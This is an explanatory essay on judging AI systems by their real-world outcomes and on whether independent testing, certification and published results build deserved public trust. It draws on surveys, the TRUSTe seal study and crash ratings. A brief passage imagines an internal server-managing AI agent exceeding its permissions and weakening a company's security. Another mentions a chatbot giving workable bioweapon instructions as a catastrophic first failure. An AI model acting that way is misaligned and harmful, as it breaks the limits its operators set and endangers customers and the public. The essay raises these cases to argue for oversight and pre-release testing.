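An employer's test of an algorithm could be correct and still miss a loss that arises when other employers use the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that an algorithm can be more accurate for any one user and still make decisions worse overall when everyone adopts it. Employers with separate methods can catch some of each other's mistakes, which they would repeat if they all used the same ranking.

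Components inside one product can also combine to cause harm. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) imagine an employee who tells a company's mental health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service then classifies the case as a crisis, a language model writes a crisis response, and the employee's moment of stress ends up as a formal report.

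Each supplier's component might pass its own test. An outcome test of the whole product could count the needless reports, but Neumann and Singh note that such audits often cannot show why something happened. They want auditors to trace how data move and change from one component to the next. The company needs that trace to know which supplier should fix the fault.

### When a measure becomes a target

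According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose a regulator ranks hospitals by how quickly patients with sepsis get antibiotics. One hospital cuts its average from 70 minutes to 35 by giving antibiotics to nearly everyone with a fever. Its staff have not falsified anything or deliberately gamed the test, and they may believe they are doing what the regulator wants. But if deaths stay the same and twice as many patients take drugs they do not need, patients are worse off.

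The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) relates Goodhart's law to performative prediction but warns against equating the two. In the bank example, defaults rise even though nobody is trying to meet a target.

The regulator can publish deaths and needless treatments alongside speed, so that a hospital cannot easily improve one figure by worsening another. It can also check a few measures that it has not announced. These steps reduce the problem but do not remove it, because a hospital can lower even its death rate by transferring dying patients elsewhere. Inspectors who talk to staff and read some patients' files may notice transfers that are not visible in the totals.

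### New uses and very many uses

If the hospital moves its sepsis alert to the children's ward, a tester can repeat the test there, but general-purpose systems such as chatbots have too many uses to test each one. If people use a chatbot for 500 kinds of task, in 20 languages and with five levels of expertise, there are 50,000 combinations. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 in each, a tester would need about 150 million trials under the zero-failure rule.

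Testers can sample real conversations, which works well for common uses but can miss rare ones. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is about how to combine two particular medicines. A random sample of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of containing none of these. If the chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, 1,000 of them are about that combination, and bad advice could injure many people before a tester noticed.

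Developers can test for rare but dangerous uses before release by deliberately asking the system questions of that kind. They will not think of everything, so users, doctors and pharmacists also need an easy way to report incidents. Testers can use even a few similar reports to decide where to look.

### Systems that the public never uses

Suppose a software company uses an AI agent to manage its own servers and never sells the agent. The agent makes no decisions about patients or claimants, so outsiders have no public outcomes to count. It could still put the public at risk by weakening the company's security and exposing its customers' data.

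The company could measure internal outcomes, such as how often the agent exceeds its permissions per 1,000 tasks, but an outside tester could verify that number only with access to the company's logs. Checking such outcomes therefore relies mostly on confidential inspection, together with a duty to report serious incidents and protection for employees who disclose them. The audits of AI developers that Brundage and colleagues propose suit this task better than a test of public outcomes.

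### Failures that must not happen once

Outcome tests can measure a harm only after someone has suffered it. This delay may be tolerable for a slightly higher rate of false alarms, but not for a failure that could kill thousands.

Suppose an AI system controls the safety valves at a chemical plant, and the public would accept at most one disaster in a million days of operation. The zero-failure rule would require about three million days without a disaster, or more than 8,000 years at one plant. Testing at 100 identical plants would still take 82 years. If the system's failure rate were exactly at the limit, there would be a 95% chance of at least one disaster during the test.

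Large accidents often follow smaller failures, which testers can count. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes, and regulators acted before anyone was hurt. A plant could likewise record every valve that closed late. But some disasters come without such warnings. A chatbot's first failure might be to give someone workable instructions for a biological weapon.

Engineers therefore have to look for such failures before release, by simulating faults and attacks and by inspecting the system's design. They can also limit the damage, for instance with a mechanical valve that the software cannot override. Pre-release tests predict behaviour in use far from perfectly, so these safeguards matter even when a system passes. If nobody can provide good evidence that a catastrophic failure is unlikely enough, the regulator can refuse permission to use the system.

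### Reasons for one person

Suppose the benefits agency wrongly accuses only 50 of its 10,000 honest claimants, and an independent tester confirms that this is far better than before. Each of the 50 still needs to know why the agency accused them and how to challenge the accusation.

European law gives people some rights to an explanation of automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the check had used personal data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that the explanation might describe how different data would have changed the result. The company that runs the software can check such a statement by changing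 the data and running it again, which avoids some of the problems with explanations that only approximate a model.

Reasons are of little use if nobody can act on them. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) want auditors to verify that people can challenge the data, reach a responsible human and get a timely remedy. Testers can measure access to appeal, but someone must examine a claimant's evidence to decide whether that claimant is honest.

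### Disputed goals and forbidden practices

A test can show that a system meets its goal even if many people reject that goal. Suppose the fraud model saves the agency £2 million a year, partly because claimants now spend more time finding documents and waiting for appeals. The agency may call this a success, while claimants may feel it has merely shifted some of its burden onto them. More data on waiting times would clarify the disagreement but not settle it.

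Ragnedda and Ruiu warn of "bias laundering", in which an institution turns a political choice into a technical target and an audit then lends authority to that target. Their power test would cover who defined the problem, who controls the system, who gains, who bears the errors, and who can contest its decisions. They would also let affected communities influence the goal before deployment. They accept that auditors should not make policy in place of legislators or courts. The power test would therefore show who made a choice, but the public and its representatives would still have to decide whether it was right.

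Some practices are wrong even if they achieve a goal everyone shares. Suppose a school runs a randomised trial of cameras that infer pupils' emotions from their faces, and exam marks rise. The EU AI Act would still forbid the cameras, because it bans emotion recognition in schools and workplaces except for medical or safety reasons. Hans de Zwart similarly opposed Amsterdam's Smart Check, no matter how well it might perform.

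Lawmakers use evidence when they decide whether to ban a practice. The AI Act's preamble, for example, cites the risk of discrimination and intrusion from emotion recognition, as well as doubts about its scientific basis. Someone who judges policies only by their results might say that any ban needs such evidence, since a rule that protects nobody from harm is hard to defend. But once a legislature has banned a practice, a school cannot exempt itself with a good test result and would have to persuade the legislature to change the law.

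## Does independent testing earn public trust?

The idea that independent testing earns public trust combines three claims: that people want such testing, that it makes them trust AI systems more, and that the systems deserve the added trust. Surveys support the first claim. There is much less evidence that testing affects trust, and the history of website seals suggests that a certificate can raise trust in companies that don't deserve it.

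### What people say they want

The broadest evidence comes from a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, which began in November 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The full results, in the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), show that 46% of people were willing to trust AI systems. Participants also responded to eight statements that began "I would be more willing to trust an AI system if". The table shows six of them.

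| Condition | Agreed |
|---|---|
| People can opt out of having their data used | 86% |
| Someone monitors its accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| A person can correct or override it | 84% |
| Laws or policies govern its use | 84% |
| It is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82% |
| An independent third party assures it | 74% |

Independent assurance came last of the eight statements, ten points behind monitoring. People may care more about whether anyone checks a system than about who does it, or the phrase may have been too vague about what the third party would do. The answers don't show how much trust would rise, because a person who agreed with all eight statements might still not trust the system.

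*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup survey in which 72% of Americans said independent experts should run safety tests before release, 48% said the government should, and 37% said each company should. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of 1,690 US adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment in June 2026. The same share wanted companies to publish their safety test results.

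Those two surveys asked about tests before release. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,202 US adults a question closer to outcome testing, about AI that makes important decisions in fields such as healthcare, hiring and welfare. Participants first read arguments for and against regulation, and most found even the arguments against it convincing. Afterwards, 78% favoured letting the government audit systems already in use and make companies fix any problems.

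The exact percentages depend on the wording of the question. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reports in *The AI Safety Majority* that support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59% to 78% when 1,007 likely voters were asked about it in eight different ways.

Many Americans who want AI oversight doubt the people who would provide it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Pew's *Americans and AI Topline* (2026) reports that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in August 2024. In both years, 59% had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide*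 (2026), respondents trusted independent scientists more than chief executives.

People can sincerely want companies to publish test results but never read them. In the same Washington AI Network survey, only 15% of Americans, and 34% of daily users, said they always check AI answers against another source. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or the AI company Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56% said they did not know enough to have an opinion.

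### Whether labels and procedures change minds

In a 2023 study of certification labels for AI, Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. Participants reported more trust in labelled AI systems and more willingness to use them, especially when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that labels could ease worries about privacy and data security, but that worries about a model's performance were harder to address. Outcome testing is meant to address worries about performance. The study measured what people said about labels, so it cannot show whether they would rely on a labelled system in practice. It also cannot show whether a label that reported outcomes would reassure them more.

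Other experiments suggest that good results may not be enough. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) studied an algorithm that divided goods among members of a group. Explaining its rules did not make participants think it fairer. They did think it fairer when they could try other divisions, discuss them and overrule the algorithm, although 80% of the groups kept its original division. Participants may have valued having a say, or they may have tried the alternatives and found nothing better, in which case they had in effect tested the outcomes themselves. An independent tester can supply that kind of evidence but cannot give people control over the decision.

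Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman (2022) varied the reasons for an algorithm's decision and the decision's result. People considered a decision illegitimate if the reasons were arbitrary or morally dubious, even when the result was good. If the reasons were acceptable, they considered good results more legitimate than bad ones. At the benefits agency, a low rate of wrong accusations might therefore not reassure claimants who learn that the fraud model penalises people for moving house often. But Martin and Waldman's participants judged single decisions, and they might have reacted differently to the results of thousands.

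None of these three studies measured how people behaved after seeing the results of a real outcome test. The best evidence about behaviour comes from online shopping. Michael Baye and John Morgan found that merchants on price-comparison sites could charge more without losing customers if they had a seal of approval. Seals can therefore influence buyers whether or not the merchants deserve them.

### Seals on untrustworthy websites

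*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined whether websites with trust seals were safer than those without. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which charged websites up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on the websites' own assessments of how they handled personal data.

Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically, to find out how the sites actually behaved. Its software gave every sign-up form a different email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed programs from each site on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. The analysis covered about half a million popular websites, including some with a stricter seal, BBBOnLine.

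| Websites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which the worst candidates are the keenest to apply. A famous shop hardly needs a seal, while a site that installs spyware has much to gain from one. A seal is good news about a site only if

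share of trustworthy sites with the seal > share of untrustworthy sites with the seal

TRUSTe failed this condition. About 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had its seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones.

TRUSTe (2006) had already rejected an earlier version of the finding, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. TRUSTe could also fairly object that SiteAdvisor's tests went beyond TRUSTe's rules, which did not limit how many emails a site could send. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replies that visitors take a seal as a general sign of good conduct. The result also held among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, so it did not arise merely because complex sites can fail more tests.

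TRUSTe's enforcement record also supports Edelman. TRUSTe concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything, and it had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of skipping more than 1,000 promised annual checks between 2006 and 2013, and the FTC (2015) approved a final settlement. The case mattered because seals are, in the regulator's words, "persuasive to consumers" (Los Angeles Times, *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*, 2014).

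Customers may be slow to learn to ignore a worthless seal. TRUSTe's first members included reputable companies, whose good name may have helped later members. None of TRUSTe's 61 members in July 1998 counted as untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later data, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 did. This comparison assumes that sites had not changed their behaviour over the years.

BBBOnLine applied about three dozen rules and required sites to belong to a local business bureau and have a satisfactory complaints record. Its members looked safer than other sites, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The stricter checks also made the scheme slow. It had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman wrote, and it later closed to new applicants.

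### Why crash ratings work better

Car crash ratings largely avoid adverse selection because manufacturers of less safe cars cannot opt out. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety usually buys cars from dealers, crashes them and publishes ratings from "good" to "poor".

Crash tests can also lower trust in a car that doesn't deserve it. In 1997 Europe's new crash-testing programme gave one star to the Rover 100, a small car with an old design. Sales of the car collapsed, and Rover soon dropped the model.

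A laboratory crash test does not measure outcomes on the road, but researchers can compare the ratings with real deaths. The institute reports that drivers of cars rated good in its original frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. Some of the difference could come from the drivers, since careful people may choose safer cars.

Manufacturers can still design for the test. In 2012 the institute introduced a crash test that hit only the front corner on the driver's side, and some companies strengthened only that side. In 2016 it ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings, and only one earned a good rating. The institute then began to rate passenger protection too.

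An AI regulator could copy the main features of car testing by choosing which systems to test and publishing every result. But it would need a legal right to a hospital's records, because it could not buy a hospital ward to test as it could buy a car.

### Trusting the overseers

Most people do not choose the AI systems that affect them the way they would choose a car. Banks, employers and public agencies apply AI to people who may not know about it, and nobody could assess every system they encounter. For these reasons, Knowles and Richards (2021) argue in *The Sanction of Authority* that the public can only trust or distrust "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the whole arrangement of rules, auditors and penalties that governs AI.

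They compare public trust in AI with trust in a doctor. Patients recognise a stranger's white coat, expect doctors to follow certain norms, and believe that someone can punish those who do not. Trust in AI would similarly require a shared understanding of what counts as trustworthy, visible consequences for breaking the rules, and auditors with enough skill and power to enforce them. These auditors would read the technical documentation on the public's behalf.

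Knowles and Richards list behaviour that should build this trust, such as publicly admitting that an AI system is harmful and withdrawing it. Hiding bad systems or letting many organisations certify themselves should erode it. They also expect public explanations of how AI works to erode trust, because these imply that people must judge the systems for themselves. Lee and colleagues' experiment only partly supports this last claim, since explaining the rules did not make the algorithm seem fairer but did not clearly make matters worse.

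The paper proposes a theory but does not test it. The University of Melbourne and KPMG survey gives the theory some support. In a statistical model of trust in AI, institutional factors had a weight of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge of AI and −0.08 for perceived risks. But a survey taken at one time cannot show whether institutional factors lead to trust, because people who already trust AI may conclude that its rules are adequate. The institutional factors also included confidence in the companies that develop AI, which Knowles and Richards distinguish from trust in the system of oversight. And 83% of participants knew of no law or policy on AI in their country, so few can have based their views on how the rules work.

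If Knowles and Richards are right, the same test result will reassure people in one country and not in another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that trust in governments to regulate AI is highest in Southeast Asia, while people in North America and Europe are more sceptical. An American agency might therefore benefit from having independent scientists run its tests. But trust in an overseer can also be misplaced, as O'Neill's distinction between being trusted and deserving trust implies. Knowles and Richards argue that trying to earn trust forces an organisation to become more trustworthy. TRUSTe is a counterexample, since it sold privacy seals for years while skipping its own checks. A regulator with power over TRUSTe eventually intervened, which fits Knowles and Richards's theory better.

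### Certificates for good outcomes

Papakonstantinou and colleagues focus more on the market, arguing that AI has become what the economist George Akerlof called a "market for lemons". Buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones discount every seller's claims, so companies earn little from being careful. In a 2026 survey they cite, 73% of 56 venture-capital practitioners agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good.

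Their remedy is an independent certificate that shows buyers whether a deployed system does good. To see whether one already exists, they scored ten schemes, chosen to represent different types. The table shows four of their measures.

| Scheme | Impact | Assurance | Lifecycle | Market signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's recommendation and assessments | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| OECD's AI principles and guidance | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
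| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Partial | Partial | Strong | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard | None | Strong | Strong | None |
| HELM Safety, a benchmark | None | Partial | Partial | None |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| IEEE CertifAIEd, a certification programme | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial |
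| Digital Trust Label, a Swiss consumer label | Partial | Strong | Partial | Strong |
| Companies' own toolkits | Partial | None | Partial | None |

Papakonstantinou and colleagues score no scheme "strong" on impact, and they report that none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. Only the Digital Trust Label gives buyers a strong signal. The scores are the team's own judgements, but the lack of any requirement to show benefit is a serious gap. A hospital's sepsis alert could satisfy the management standard, the EU's rules and NIST's framework without helping patients.

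The proposed certificate would have several tiers, like the environmental ratings for buildings. For the lowest tier, outsiders would verify evidence that many responsible companies already produce, such as safety tests, monitoring logs and incident records. Higher tiers would require increasingly strong evidence of good outcomes. The law would still set the minimum standard.

Edelman's study shows how certification could fail. Suppose 1,000 companies each sell one AI product, and 900 of the products are sound and 100 are unsafe. Companies with unsafe products are more eager to be certified, so 60 of those 100 apply, compared with 180 of the other 900. The table compares a certifier that accepts every applicant with one that tests outcomes and passes 90% of sound products and 10% of unsafe ones.

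| | Accepts every applicant | Tests outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Sound products certified | 180 of 900 | 162 of 900 |
| Unsafe products certified | 60 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Unsafe share of certified products | 25% | 3.6% |
| Unsafe share of uncertified products | 5.3% | 11.3% |

The same companies applied for both certificates, but the lax one is a warning sign, as TRUSTe's seal was, while the strict one is a good sign. Edelman's objection therefore may not apply to the proposal's higher tiers if their outcome tests are sound. The lowest tier is more vulnerable, because a careless company can also write policies and keep logs. Outside verification should make it better than TRUSTe's self-assessments, but verifying that a log exists does not show that anyone is better off. If every tier carried a similar logo, companies could get most of the commercial benefit from the easiest one.

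Papakonstantinou and colleagues recognise that industry can capture certifiers. They call for public-interest oversight, regular checks that different certifiers apply the same standards, and certifiers without conflicts of interest. But they do not settle who would pay or when a certifier must withdraw a certificate. If companies choose and pay their certifiers, those certifiers could face the same incentives that made Gujarat's pollution auditors lenient.

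They also hope that large buyers will require the certificate, as many now do for SOC 2, an audit of how companies protect customers' data. This would reduce adverse selection, because companies with good products would have to apply too. But a refusal would also cost a company much more in lost sales, so certifiers would face more pressure to approve.

### Publishing results that can lower trust

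A list of certified products leaves out the systems that failed. For trust to fall when it should, a tester has to publish the name of every system it set out to test, including those that failed and those whose owners refused access. The entry for a sepsis alert could report a fall in deaths from 12 to 9 per thousand patients compared with similar wards, with a plausible range from 7 fewer deaths to 1 more. Readers could then see that the result is encouraging but does not yet establish that the alert saves lives.

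Testers who admit uncertainty may lose little public trust. In experiments with 5,780 participants, published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles, David Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that giving a numerical range hardly reduced trust in a figure or its source, while vague verbal warnings reduced it somewhat more. The experiments were about facts such as unemployment figures, so the effect might differ for test results on a system that decides someone's medical care.

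A certifier should announce a withdrawal as prominently as it announced the award, with the date and the reason. It should also publish complaints. Edelman suggests that regulators could require this or collect the complaints themselves, much as the US Department of Transportation does for airlines. Edelman would also consider making certifiers liable for negligent mistakes. TRUSTe's terms forbade visitors to rely on its certifications, even though the seal's only purpose was to give visitors something to rely on.

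Researchers could check whether published results help people trust the right systems. They could randomly assign patients to read a favourable report on an alert, an unfavourable one or no report. Suppose 40% of patients who read no report are willing to have the hospital use the alert. If the share is 60% among those who read the favourable report and 20% among those who read the unfavourable one, patients are responding to the evidence. If it is 60% in both groups, they are responding only to the fact that someone ran a test, and an unsafe alert would gain as much trust as a good one. A stronger study would also record what people do, such as whether claimants appeal more often after a bad report on the benefits agency's fraud model.
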